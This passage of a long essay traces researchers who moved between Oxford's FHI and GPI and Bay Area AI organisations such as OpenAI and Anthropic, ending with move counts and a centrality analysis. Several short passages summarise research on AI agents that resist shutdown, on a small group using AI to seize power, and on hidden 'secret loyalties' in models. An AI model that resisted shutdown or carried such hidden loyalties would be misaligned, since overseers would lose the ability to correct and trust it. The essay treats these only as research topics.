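| Miles Brundage | Research fellow, 2016–2018 | OpenAI, San Francisco, 2018 | AVERI (early 2026) |
| Jade Leung | Governance researcher, from about 2017 | OpenAI, about 2021 | AI Security Institute, London (2025) |
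| Cullen O'Keefe | Governance affiliate, about 2019 | OpenAI, about 2020 | Institute for Law & AI (2025) |
| Allan Dafoe | Director of the programme, 2017–2021 | DeepMind, London, 2021 | Google DeepMind, London (2025) |
| Helen Toner | Governance affiliate, 2018 | CSET, Washington, 2019 | CSET, Washington (2025) |

### The malicious-use report

Brundage's move shows how a laboratory could get to know a researcher before hiring him. In 2017 FHI held a workshop on how criminals, governments and others might misuse AI. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), listed Brundage first among 26 authors. Garfinkel, Dafoe and Evans were among the FHI authors. Jack Clark, who ran policy at OpenAI, was the third author and Amodei was the last. Toner, then at Open Philanthropy, was the fourth. Others came from Cambridge, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and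 several security organisations.

One of its arguments is that AI could reduce the labour an attack requires. A fraudster can email the same clumsy message to a million people, or study one victim and write something convincing. The second approach works better but takes skilled labour, which limits how many people it can reach. If an AI system can do the research and the writing, the fraudster can send convincing messages to many more people. The report applied similar reasoning to physical attacks, such as those with drones, and to political propaganda. Among other things, it recommended that AI researchers think about misuse before they publish and consider releasing some work less openly than was usual in the field.

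Brundage joined OpenAI later in 2018. Clark and Amodei had by then spent about a year on a project he led, so they knew how he worked and what he thought the company should do. There is no record of who first suggested the job. But OpenAI and FHI were already connected before he moved, and the connection made the move more likely, whereas the usual picture is of a person who moves and then connects two organisations.

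Most of the 26 authors never worked for an AI laboratory. Toner had also worked on AI policy for years in San Francisco and Washington before she joined OpenAI's board, so her part in the report can't alone explain her appointment.

### What governance researchers brought to the laboratories

OpenAI followed something close to the report's advice a year later. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of harm. Brundage and Clark helped write the company's report on the staged release.

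Both FHI and OpenAI were familiar with the idea of staged release by the time Brundage moved between them. Bostrom had published a paper in 2017 on the advantages and risks of openness in AI development, so FHI had been working on the question before Brundage left. Clark and Amodei had signed the same recommendation as Brundage while they were at OpenAI, and could have acted on it even if he had stayed in Oxford. Brundage probably added time and expertise, since someone had to work out what evidence of misuse would look like and who should check for it.

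The technical and governance researchers also worked together on publication norms. In 2021 Leike, Dafoe and four others published a paper, which Sandberg lists with FHI's work on ethics, about requiring AI researchers to discuss the wider effects of their work. A major conference had started asking for such statements the year before. Also in 2021, Leike joined OpenAI and Dafoe joined DeepMind, companies whose own papers such a requirement would cover.

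Governance researchers also gave the companies a way to organise policy work. A lobbyist can follow a bill through a legislature, while a researcher with an agenda like Dafoe's studies how competition between companies affects safety, or how rival states could check that each is keeping an agreement. Brundage's group at OpenAI and Dafoe's at DeepMind published research on such questions. The work could also serve the companies' interests, because a firm that employs the leading experts on a possible rule has more influence over how lawmakers write it.

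The windfall clause is a harder case. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in March 2019, almost a year before O'Keefe's paper, with the excess going to the nonprofit that controlled the company, so it didn't get the idea of limiting its profits from hiring him. But Bostrom had suggested a version of the windfall clause in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and OpenAI's founders knew the book. Oxford may therefore have influenced the cap through Bostrom's book, long before anyone moved.

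### Ideas or scarce specialists

The laboratories may have taken up Oxford's ideas and hired the people who had them, or they may have needed rare specialists, some of whom happened to be at FHI.

Leike gave the best evidence that qualified people were scarce. He told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind's safety team wanted to hire more people with a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience, but that too few of them were interested in safety. He thought the shortage of talent was much more serious than any shortage of money. He also thought that safety research needed the same skills as other machine learning, and that people often moved into it before they had those skills. By this standard, FHI was not where a technical researcher should train. Leike had trained in Canberra, and his six months in Oxford added little to the qualifications he said DeepMind wanted.

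For governance, the two explanations are hard to separate. In 2017 no university department trained people to advise an AI company on how to release a dangerous model. FHI had written an agenda for the subject and was paying several people to work on it. If OpenAI wanted a specialist, it would probably find one at FHI or among FHI's collaborators, and that person's expertise would lie in ideas that FHI had helped to develop. Oxford therefore deserves more of the credit here than in Leike's case, but not all of it, because OpenAI staff helped to write the report that did most to establish Brundage's reputation.

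A better test of whether a company has adopted an idea is whether the work continues after the person who brought it leaves. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team in May 2024, when Leike and Sutskever resigned. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products. In October, when Brundage resigned, the company also disbanded the team he advised on readiness for AGI. Leung had already gone, and O'Keefe left the same year. OpenAI moved some of the remaining staff to other teams and kept some of the practices these people had worked on, such as testing models for misuse before release. But two groups that depended on prominent individuals ended when those individuals left, which suggests that some of OpenAI's safety expertise left with them.

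The comparison is less clear at Google DeepMind. Dafoe was still in his post there in 2025, so there was no evidence yet of whether his work would continue without him.

### London and Washington

Only three of the six, Brundage, Leung and O'Keefe, went straight from an affiliation with FHI to a job in the Bay Area circle, all at OpenAI. Leike and Dafoe went to DeepMind in London, and Toner to Washington. In their latest known posts, only Leike was at an organisation in the Bay Area circle. Leung and Dafoe were in London, and Toner was in Washington. Brundage and O'Keefe had left OpenAI for nonprofits outside both circles.

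Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, and since they are among FHI's best-known alumni, a list of everyone who worked on governance there might look different. Still, the result fits their work. A researcher who trains large models needs the computers of a company that builds them, and most of those companies are around San Francisco. Someone who writes rules for the companies has at least as much reason to be near a government. Leung had already written about British policy before she went to California, so her return to London was less of a change than her job at OpenAI.

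Although Toner lived in Washington and had never been on OpenAI's staff, for two years her part-time seat on its board gave her more formal authority over the company than Brundage, Leung or O'Keefe ever had as full-time employees. In November 2023 she was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, its chief executive. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

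## Philosophers who moved: Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith and the people of the Global Priorities Institute

Amanda Askell joined OpenAI's policy team in 2018, the same year as Miles Brundage, and the two wrote a paper with Gillian Hadfield on cooperation in AI development, according to Girl Geek X's *Amanda Askell*. Askell had studied at Oxford, but her own biography lists no post at FHI or GPI, whereas Brundage's career included one. A count of moves from Oxford to California would include her only if a degree is enough.

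### Amanda Askell's route through New York

Askell took a BPhil, Oxford's two-year graduate degree in philosophy, and then a doctorate at New York University (NYU). Humantic AI's *Amanda Askell*, an aggregated profile, dates the BPhil to 2009–2011, her job at OpenAI to November 2018–February 2021 and her start at Anthropic to March 2021. Aggregated profiles are weak evidence for exact months, but Mint's *Who is Amanda Askell?* gives the same years for both companies, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell* describes her as an OpenAI researcher in connection with an April 2019 event.

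Askell's doctorate was on infinite ethics, which asks what happens to moral principles if the universe contains infinitely many people. For example, two worlds might contain the same people, numbered with whole numbers that run forever in both directions. In the first world, everyone from zero upwards is happy and everyone else is miserable. In the second, only people from one upwards are happy. The first world seems better under the Pareto principle, because person zero gains and nobody loses. But both worlds contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, arranged in the same way, so if it doesn't matter who is who, they look equally good. We have to give up one of these principles, and people may rely on it in ordinary cases too.

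Askell told Wiblin and Harris, in *Amanda Askell on tackling the ethics of infinity* (2018), that such results were important but not urgent. Her main conclusion was that nobody should act as if a single ethical theory were definitely true.

Askell had just defended her thesis and was considering not applying for academic jobs, although she had been preparing for one since her early twenties. She thought academics had less freedom than people assume. A new philosopher in the United States has five to seven years to earn tenure by publishing in top journals, and may have to set aside an important paper that no journal would take. She thought an organisation that shared her values might give her more freedom. She had already started some research on the ethics and policy of AI. Years later, in Mint's *This philosopher is teaching AI to have morals*, she was blunter about her doubts about the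 thesis, saying she had been "writing a document for, like, 17 people".

At OpenAI, Askell worked on using debates between AI systems to make them safer, and on measuring how well people do tasks so that researchers could compare AI with them. Mint reports that she left amid concerns that the company did not prioritize safety enough.

Askell now leads the Anthropic team that shapes the character of Claude, the company's AI model. Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, calls her the primary author of Claude's "constitution", a document of about 30,000 words that describes how the model should think and behave. Anthropic released the latest version in January 2026. In training, Claude criticises and revises its own answers by comparing them with written principles of this kind. Askell told Valentine that the document is meant to explain Claude's situation and what matters, so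 that the model can use good judgment in difficult cases. She also wants models to be very responsive to human oversight while people are still learning how far to trust them.

Her approach fits what she said in 2018, because someone who is not certain that any ethical theory is right has a reason to teach judgment instead of one theory's rules. But this is an inference from two interviews eight years apart, and the lesson came from work she did in New York.

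Askell credits Oxford with very little. She writes on her website that she has been involved in effective altruism since around 2010, during her BPhil, but doesn't say that the university led her to it. The clearest Oxford idea in her 2018 interview is "cluelessness", a problem that Hilary Greaves had written about. Saving a stranger's life might lead to the birth of a dictator or of a great benefactor, and one could argue that such remote possibilities cancel out. Greaves pointed to harder cases, such as a very large donation that might change a country's whole economy, where we may have no reason to think that the unknown good and bad effects are equally likely. Askell could have learned this from Greaves's paper without living in Oxford.

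### Joe Carlsmith's overlapping posts

In a 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith recalls first hearing about AI risk in 2013, at something like a picnic, from a man who worked at FHI. Carlsmith laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*, but the man didn't laugh. Carlsmith was then taking the BPhil at Oxford, with a thesis on hypocrisy and accountability. He later talked to more people, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decided the argument was strong enough to take seriously, although it still felt abstract. While working at FHI in 2017–18, he asked someone in the kitchen late one night how to imagine an AI killing people, and the person answered "whirling knives".

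The dates below are those that Carlsmith gives in *Carlsmith CV*.

| Dates | Oxford | United States |
|---|---|---|
| To June 2014 | BPhil student | None |
| Autumn 2016–summer 2018 | From autumn 2017, research assistant to Toby Ord, FHI and Centre for Effective Altruism | Doctoral student at NYU, until spring 2018 |
| Autumn 2018–autumn 2019 | None | Research analyst, Open Philanthropy |
| Autumn 2019–spring 2023 | Doctoral student, with an FHI scholarship | Research analyst, later senior research analyst, Open Philanthropy |
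| Spring 2023–autumn 2025 | None | Senior research analyst, later senior adviser, Open Philanthropy |
| From November 2025 | None | Anthropic |

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he started working full-time at Open Philanthropy at the beginning of 2019, a few months later than the date on his CV. He also mentions a project he did as a trial employee, which probably accounts for the difference.

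For about three and a half years, Carlsmith therefore worked for Open Philanthropy while studying for a doctorate with FHI's support. Patel introduced him by both roles when interviewing him for a podcast. One of his two supervisors was Greaves, GPI's first director. The CV doesn't show how much of this time he spent in Oxford, but it does show that he took the same work to both places. In April 2021 he finished a report for Open Philanthropy on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and the next month he presented it at GPI. In June 2022 he was on a panel with Stuart Russell and Owain Evans at a conference of Russell's Berkeley centre, and in July he spoke at a GPI retreat.

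His dissertation also covered subjects that interested people in both circles. One part, like Askell's thesis, was on infinite ethics. Another compared two rules for reasoning from the fact that one exists, a problem Katja Grace had worked on before she founded AI Impacts.

Grace also contributed to the 2023 essay, in which Carlsmith argues that people who become more worried each time they see a better AI system should have expected to. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. If someone gives a 1% chance to an AI catastrophe but thinks it more than 50% likely that they will one day say 2%, that average is already above 1%, so they should raise their estimate now. Carlsmith thanks Grace for long discussions, and she supplied a comparison with the Second World War, which was abstract in 1935 only because it hadn't happened yet.

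At Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith joined, and eventually led, a team that investigated the beliefs behind the organisation's spending on AI. The team wanted careful readers to be able to follow its reasoning and find mistakes, even if they didn't trust Open Philanthropy's staff. In his farewell post, he writes that the job gave him a better version of the philosophical career he had hoped for as a student, with fewer academic constraints. Askell had expected much the same benefit from leaving academia.

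Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's constitution, about two months before the company released the current version. He has some sympathy with the objection that it's easy to write an instruction forbidding an AI to take over the world, but hard to build an AI that follows instructions at all. But he thinks an AI could also cause a catastrophe while obeying, much as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. He adds that behaviour can fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience, and that these ambiguous cases may matter too.

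Another objection is that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry about AI safety. Carlsmith accepts that this could make them think alike or discourage them from criticising the company, and writes that he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the problem. Anthropic agreed that he needs approval only for public writing about his work there, and he says that losing the ability to write publicly would be a strong reason to leave.

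The Oxford nonprofit Forethought has a page about Joe Carlsmith, but it lists Anthropic as his workplace and mentions no role at Forethought, so it isn't enough to show a current tie to Oxford.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's paper on growth

Leopold Aschenbrenner had a shorter connection with Oxford. Summaries of his career list an internship at FHI, a place on the Future Fund's team until the team resigned in November 2022, and then a job at OpenAI. The Global Priorities Institute lists a working paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), that he wrote with its affiliate Philip Trammell, but does not identify him as staff or an affiliate.

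Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress can make an eventual catastrophe less likely, even if it raises the danger for a while. Suppose a dangerous stage of technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 5% if humanity takes 50 years to get through it, but about 2.5% if it takes 25. This assumes that the yearly risk stays about the same. If moving twice as fast also doubled the yearly risk, speed alone would not lower the total. Growth also makes people richer, so giving up some consumption for safety is less of a sacrifice.

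Aschenbrenner's internship counts as a visit, so it connects him to the Oxford circle. The paper doesn't count as a tie, although it is much better evidence that he worked on Oxford's questions. He also kept in touch with people in the field after the Future Fund collapsed, since Carlsmith thanks him for comments on the 2023 essay.

### Where GPI's trainees and staff went

GPI lists 14 placements from its predoctoral programme in economics, all at universities rather than AI organisations. Nine were in the United States, including at Berkeley and Stanford, and five were in Europe.

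These placements are weak evidence of where the trainees will end up. A predoctoral programme prepares people for a doctorate, so a university was the natural next step for nearly all of them. In early 2017 Askell and Carlsmith were both doctoral students in New York, and a list of placements would have made them look like future professors. Some of GPI's economists could still join an AI company after their doctorates.

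Where GPI's staff went next is more informative, but few of their moves are documented. Lucius Caviola, a senior research fellow at GPI from 2023 to 2025, is now an assistant professor at Cambridge and directs a research group on digital minds there. Eva Vivalt had a professorship in Toronto to return to. William MacAskill went to Forethought, and Patrick Butlin to a nonprofit that works on the welfare of AI systems. None of these four joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy or MIRI, but GPI had about two dozen staff, and four are too few to show that none of the others did.

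Elliott Thornley moved from San Francisco back to Oxford. The University of Oxford's page *Elliott Thornley* lists an Oxford doctorate from 2019 to 2022, a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2023, and then a post at GPI. While there, he wrote several papers on designing AI agents that don't resist being switched off, the problem Stuart Armstrong had worked on at FHI more than ten years earlier. The Center is outside the Bay Area circle, so his return doesn't count as a move between the circles, but it shows that a philosopher could spend time with AI safety researchers in California and still prefer an Oxford institute.

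GPI probably attracted people who already wanted academic careers. One of its aims was to get more academics to work on its questions. Askell told Wiblin and Harris in 2018, the year GPI opened, that more academic institutions with links to effective altruism were appearing and that these could offer some of the freedom she wanted, but she chose OpenAI. Someone who preferred publishing in journals and holding a university post had good reason to choose GPI, and would have less reason to join an AI company when GPI closed.

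### Research on the moral status of AI

The GPI research most likely to interest AI companies was on whether AI systems could matter morally. GPI lists nine papers under "Digital Minds", and six of its staff wrote at least one of them. Bostrom and Shulman had been writing about the subject at FHI since 2021. Sandberg says FHI hoped to show that neglected topics were worth studying and then hand them over to others, and this one did move to other organisations.

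One of the nine papers is *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). Robert Long, a former FHI researcher, was its first author, and Butlin was the only one of the ten authors whom GPI marks as staff. The paper argues for a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or capable enough of setting and pursuing their own goals to deserve moral concern. It says AI companies should acknowledge the question, start testing their systems for signs of either, and prepare policies in case they find some.

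By 2025 both men were at Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, which Long led. Eleos has close contacts in the Bay Area, but it is neither an AI laboratory nor a university group, so strictly it falls outside the Bay Area circle. Counting it would give GPI one known move to California. A third author, Kyle Fish, joined an AI laboratory, Anthropic, in 2024 to work on the welfare of its models, but GPI doesn't identify him as staff.

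Anthropic also heard about AI welfare from other Oxford-trained philosophers. Carlsmith took part in an Eleos workshop in February 2025, and in May he gave a talk at Anthropic on how to think about AI welfare, six months before he started work there. Observer's *Anthropic Philosopher Amanda Askell Says Claude May Replace Her Job One Day* (2026) reports that Askell warned against ruling out AI sentience entirely and thinks models may already have a "functional equivalence" to emotions in some cases. She told Valentine that Anthropic should try to create something that is "good to be", as well as good for people. GPI's research could therefore reach Anthropic through a published paper, a workshop and a future employee's talk, without anyone leaving GPI for Anthropic.

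### Whether a degree is a tie

The argument for counting degrees is that students meet people. Carlsmith heard about AI risk at a social event while studying for a degree, and Askell became involved in effective altruism during hers. A classics and philosophy graduate who became head of marketing at 80,000 Hours remembers, in the University of Oxford's *Alumni Stories*, finding a local effective altruism group, whose members were applying philosophical ideas to their own lives. The friendships students form can last for decades, longer than many jobs do.

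In all three cases, though, the contact came from people outside the course, and most Oxford philosophy students must have had similar chances to meet them. If the BPhil takes 30 students a year, 180 people started it between 2008 and 2013, and Askell and Carlsmith are about 1% of them. Even if another eight went into AI safety, about 94% did not. A rate of 1% could still be high compared with other universities, but checking would require tracing the later careers of whole year groups at Oxford and elsewhere.

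The same reasoning would also make NYU a link to San Francisco. Askell and Carlsmith were both doctoral students there, and Askell spent more than three times as long at NYU as at Oxford. But NYU had no institute like FHI. If we credit only the Oxford degree, we are crediting the institutes near it, and we can check a student's ties to those institutes directly.

Some Oxford graduates reached Berkeley without studying philosophy. Joe Benton took a doctorate in Oxford's statistics department on the theory of diffusion models, a type of AI best known for generating images. He has worked at Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and Russell's group in Berkeley. Jan Leike's account of the shortage of machine learning researchers suggests that safety organisations had reason to want someone with that training, and they would have had the same reason if he had studied elsewhere.

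Graduate study should therefore count as a tie only if an organisation in one of the circles paid for it or gave the student a place to work. By this rule, Carlsmith's first Oxford degree doesn't count, but his year with Ord and his doctorate do. Askell has no tie to the Oxford circle, while Aschenbrenner has one if the report of his internship is correct.

The rule misses something important about Carlsmith. The conversation at the picnic took place during the degree that the rule doesn't count, and by the time FHI was supporting his doctorate he already had a job at Open Philanthropy. But counting every degree would be worse. Any Oxford graduate hired by OpenAI or Anthropic would then count as a broker, including engineers and lawyers, and the number of links would depend mainly on how many students Oxford teaches.

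## People who moved to Oxford, and people who stayed there

Eric Drexler left California for an Oxford institute before Elliott Thornley did. He joined FHI in 2011, three years before Nick Beckstead left it for San Francisco. Drexler was already known for nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom, and in the 1980s he had co-founded the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that promotes it. The Foresight Institute is outside the Bay Area circle, so his arrival doesn't count as a move between the circles, but it shows that Oxford could attract an established figure from California when FHI was still small.

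### Drexler's case against the single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), an FHI technical report, Drexler argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that has a goal, makes plans, improves itself and resists anyone who tries to stop it. Bostrom and MIRI had mostly pictured it this way, but Drexler thought the picture was based too closely on human minds.

Drexler started from the way companies already develop AI. Engineers build a system for a task, such as translation, then test it and release it. If AI keeps improving, it will gradually automate more tasks, including those that make up AI research, which will speed up that research. AI can then help improve AI without any system rewriting itself, because one set of tools designs and tests the next. Once these tools can produce a service for almost any task on request, the whole collection is as capable as a general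 intelligence, even if no single part of it is. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop in Puerto Rico, he described the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

Translation was his example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. Suppose developers reward a system for translating a letter well and penalise it for using computing time. It may have more knowledge of history and chemistry than any human translator, but its task ends when the letter is translated. Acquiring more computers or staying switched on would only lower its score. Both would raise the score of a system that had to maximise the number of letters translated over the next century. On this view, the danger comes from open-ended goals, which intelligence alone doesn't produce.

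Drexler supported this point with Bostrom's own "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom had used the thesis to warn that a very intelligent system need not be kind, and Drexler used it to argue that such a system also need not care about anything beyond its current task.

One objection is that people will build open-ended agents anyway, because they want a system that can run a business or fight a war without supervision. Drexler accepted that armies and companies may hand over tactical decisions, where speed matters. He thought they had much less reason to hand over strategy, where the stakes are higher and people have time to judge an AI's advice. This is less reassuring if a rival gains an advantage by delegating more. He also warned that AI services could help criminals and make dangerous agents easier to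 build.

Drexler's colleague Sandberg writes that the report, finished just before large language models took off, anticipated many later developments, which is only partly right. Companies do sell AI as a service, but one language model can translate, write code and give advice, whereas Drexler had expected separate specialised systems. Four years later he acknowledged this, and also that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought.

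FHI published a book-length argument against a central assumption of its director's best-known book. Drexler's disagreement probably came more from his field than from California. He had spent his career working out what engineers could build, and he approached AI the same way.

### Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Forethought

Tom Davidson is the best example of someone who worked for an organisation in the Bay Area circle and later joined one in Oxford. His staff biography, Forethought's *Tom Davidson*, lists earlier jobs as a senior research fellow at Open Philanthropy and a research scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute. It gives no dates, so he may have come to Forethought directly from Open Philanthropy or by way of the institute. It also omits where he lived while he worked for Open Philanthropy. He had earlier taken a master's degree in physics and philosophy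 in Oxford.

Forethought began in mid-2024, a few months after FHI closed. Its founding announcement, *Forethought*, lists Davidson, William MacAskill, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar as co-founders. The project grew out of a series of seminars, and the founders started it with what remained of an older organisation, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. MacAskill was an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024, according to his website, and Forethought's *William MacAskill* also describes him as a co-founder of GPI. Forethought fits the definition of the Oxford circle reasonably well because of MacAskill's ties to Oxford and because it has employed former FHI researchers.

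The founders had two models, FHI and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team. Davidson and Joe Carlsmith had both worked on that team. Davidson therefore brought to Oxford a way of working he had learned at a San Francisco grantmaker, much as Beckstead had taken Oxford's ideas to San Francisco ten years earlier.

Forethought's researchers think that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen within a few years. They study the problems this would cause, other than the risk of losing control of AI. In 2025 Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a paper on how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems that did their jobs could remove that obstacle. A Forethought staff member has also worked with AI companies on checking models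 for "secret loyalties", meaning hidden training to serve one person or group.

Davidson and MacAskill published two articles in March 2026 on what character an AI system should have, including whether it should sometimes act for the good of society without being asked. Amanda Askell and Carlsmith work on much the same subject at Anthropic. Forethought counts Carlsmith, Drexler and Toby Ord among its outside collaborators.

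In late 2026, Forethought's *About us* listed 14 staff, nine of them researchers. Davidson and MacAskill were the only senior research fellows. Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI researcher, was no longer on the list. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse* had described him as a Forethought research fellow when he spoke at Harvard that April. Forethought relies on private donors. According to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it had enough money to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026 and wanted another $3.9 million to expand.

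Forethought offers researchers a desk in Oxford or at Constellation, the Berkeley centre where Owain Evans's group has its offices, and can usually sponsor a British or American visa, according to its *Careers* page. It would like researchers based outside Oxford to visit about once a quarter and to join seminars by video at 8 a.m. Californian time, which is 4 p.m. in Oxford. Someone in Berkeley could therefore join the Oxford circle without moving, though the staff list doesn't show who works where.

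### Those who stayed at FHI and GPI

FHI's senior staff considered saving the institute by leaving the university, joining one of its colleges or moving to the physics faculty. Ough reports that they were reluctant to leave because they valued their association with Oxford. People who felt that way had a reason to turn down a job in California, although nobody has recorded how many such offers they received.

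Ord is the clearest example of someone who stayed. He was at FHI from its early years until it closed, and he now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, also part of the university. He also advised the office of the UN secretary-general, and Boris Johnson quoted his book *The Precipice* in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

Sandberg also stayed at FHI until it closed, after 18 years there. He has since joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, so he left the Oxford circle without joining the Californian one. Stuart Armstrong had already left FHI for a start-up.

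Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned from FHI in August 2021. His Forethought profile now lists him as a research consultant, and Forethought published at least six of his articles in the first four months of 2026. Most are about using AI to help people reason and coordinate better. He wrote one with Finnveden, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, so he has collaborated with someone from the Bay Area circle without having held a job there.

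Ben Garfinkel changed employers but stayed in the same professional circle when FHI's governance programme became independent in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI. His last confirmed post is director of the Centre. Hilary Greaves was a professor of philosophy at Oxford as well as GPI's first director, so she did not depend on the institute for a job. There is no sign that she took a post in the Bay Area, but it is unclear what she has done since GPI closed.

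Bostrom was in an Alpine chalet working on a new book when the university closed FHI, and he told Ough that the end came as a relief. He spent part of 2024 promoting *Deep Utopia*, which asks what people would do with their lives if the development of superintelligent AI went well. His website has since listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Macrostrategy is FHI's old term for studying how present actions affect humanity's long-term future, so he evidently carried on with the same work. He is not known to have joined any organisation in the Bay Area circle.

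### Visitors, summer fellows and Trajan House

Far more people spent a few weeks at FHI than held a job there. Sandberg remembers a changing group of interns, summer fellows and academic visitors alongside the 40 staff. A floor plan from October 2019 shows the old offices at their most crowded, when visitors were nearly always working in the meeting rooms too.

The two-year Research Scholars Programme was a more serious commitment. FHI started it because applicants for its jobs tended to have narrow interests and little wish to connect their research with anyone else's. Scholars were employees, so one who came from Berkeley would count as having moved to Oxford.

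FHI's move to Trajan House in 2021 made casual contact easier. GPI and several nonprofits had offices in the same building, and the planners designed the shared lunch room so that staff and visitors would meet. A visitor from California could talk to people from several organisations in one afternoon. But FHI moved in during the pandemic and the hiring freeze, so it had fewer staff for visitors to meet, and its senior researchers came in less often than before.

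People at Trajan House also travelled to places other than the Bay Area. In the summer of 2022, many of them were going back and forth to the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried was planning his philanthropy. Those trips ended when FTX collapsed a few months later. By contrast, when FHI and the Foresight Institute held a workshop on brain emulation in Oxford in 2023, many participants from FHI's first workshop on the subject, in 2007, attended. Visits could evidently keep a research community together for 16 years, at least when people had a specific subject to come back for.

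Visiting is a weaker form of movement than taking a job, because a short stay gives people little time to start a project or learn how an institute makes decisions. Visits are also much harder to trace, because FHI never published a full list of its visitors.

### Moves in each direction

The table lists people who had a tie to one circle and later took a post or title in the other. It leaves out people whose only tie to the first circle was a visit, and people who worked elsewhere between FHI and a Bay Area organisation.

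| Period | Oxford to the Bay Area | Bay Area to Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2011 | None known | None known |
| 2012–2017 | Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey | Carl Shulman (associate title) |
| 2018–2021 | Miles Brundage, Joe Carlsmith, Cullen O'Keefe, Jade Leung | Helen Toner (affiliate title) |
| 2022–2026 | Owain Evans | Tom Davidson (possibly after a government job) |
| After 2017, year unknown | Andrew Snyder-Beattie | None known |

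Eight people went from Oxford to the Bay Area and three went the other way, though none of the three is known to have physically moved from California to Oxford. Toner was in Beijing during her year as an Oxford affiliate, Shulman's title didn't require him to live in Oxford, and Davidson may have been in Britain all along. O'Keefe, one of the eight, was also only an Oxford affiliate. Without Toner, Shulman and O'Keefe, the count is seven to one.

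The gap narrows if we allow visits, jobs in between and any Californian employer. Jan Leike and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who Sandberg confirms was an intern at FHI, then join the first group. Robert Long and Patrick Butlin also join it if their nonprofit, Eleos AI, counts as Californian. Drexler and Thornley join the second group, which makes the count 12 to five.

Under either rule, more people left Oxford than arrived, but the timing suggests that the location of jobs was a large part of the reason. Four of the eight departures happened from 2018 to 2021, when OpenAI was building up its policy staff and FHI went from its largest size to a hiring freeze. After 2020, a researcher in Berkeley who wanted to work at FHI would have found it very hard to get a job there. Forethought has opened a few positions in Oxford since 2024, far fewer than the AI companies have in San Francisco.

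The count is also more likely to include moves to famous employers. Someone who leaves FHI for OpenAI is likely to appear in the press, but someone who left a Berkeley group to spend two years in Oxford as a research scholar might appear only on an old web page. Five more arrivals like that would make arrivals equal departures in the stricter count. Unrecorded departures would widen the gap again, and there are probably some, since Ough writes that FHI produced a generation of researchers who now work in leading AI laboratories, think tanks and government agencies. FHI's employment records could show how many of its staff moved each way, but the university has not published them.

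## How much the connection depends on a few people

Betweenness centrality and the removal test can give a rough idea of whether the connection between the two circles depended on the people who moved, which a count of moves doesn't show.

### Betweenness and the removal test

Betweenness centrality measures how often a person lies on the shortest paths between other people. If Ravi knows Ruth and Ruth knows Tom, but Ravi and Tom have never met, the shortest path from Ravi to Tom passes through Ruth. Each pair of other people has a fraction of shortest paths between them that pass through the person being scored. The person's score is the average of these fractions over all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 1.

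Suppose three people in Oxford all know each other, as do three people in Berkeley. X knows one person in each group, and the groups have no other contact, so removing X would split the network in two. The six people other than X form 15 pairs. Six of these pairs are within one city and are connected without X. In the other nine, every path between the two people goes through X, so X scores 9/15, or 0.6.

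If we add Y, who knows the same two people as X, each of the nine pairs has two equally short paths, one through X and one through Y. X therefore gets half a point for each pair, or 4.5 in total. The number of pairs also rises to 21, because Y now counts among the others. X keeps the same contacts but loses most of the score, which drops to 4.5/21, or about 0.21. Removing X also no longer splits the network.

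The person in Oxford whom X and Y both know is still a bottleneck. Her two Oxford friends can reach five people (X, Y and the three in Berkeley) only through her, and she provides one of the two shortest paths between X and Y. That gives her 10.5 out of 21, or 0.5. A second traveller makes the connection safer only if the two don't depend on the same contact. Shulman wrote his FHI papers mainly with Bostrom, and Beckstead's case for funding FHI also relied on Bostrom, so those two careers were less independent than they look. Evans and Armstrong had their own collaborators in California.

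The score treats all ties as equal. A co-author of eight years and a visitor of three weeks are both one step away.

### Fifteen careers in three periods

The table sorts the ties of fifteen people who had posts or titles on both sides. A dash marks a period with no dated tie.

| Person | To 2014 | 2015–2020 | 2021–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katja Grace | FHI (visit), MIRI | MIRI | — |
| Carl Shulman | MIRI | FHI, Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy |
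| Nick Beckstead | FHI, Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy, Centre for Effective Altruism (board) | Open Philanthropy (to 2021), Centre for Effective Altruism (board) |
| Daniel Dewey | FHI | Open Philanthropy | — |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | FHI, MIRI (doubtful) | — |
| Jan Leike | — | FHI | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | — | FHI, OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Cullen O'Keefe | — | FHI, OpenAI | OpenAI |
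| Jade Leung | — | FHI | OpenAI |
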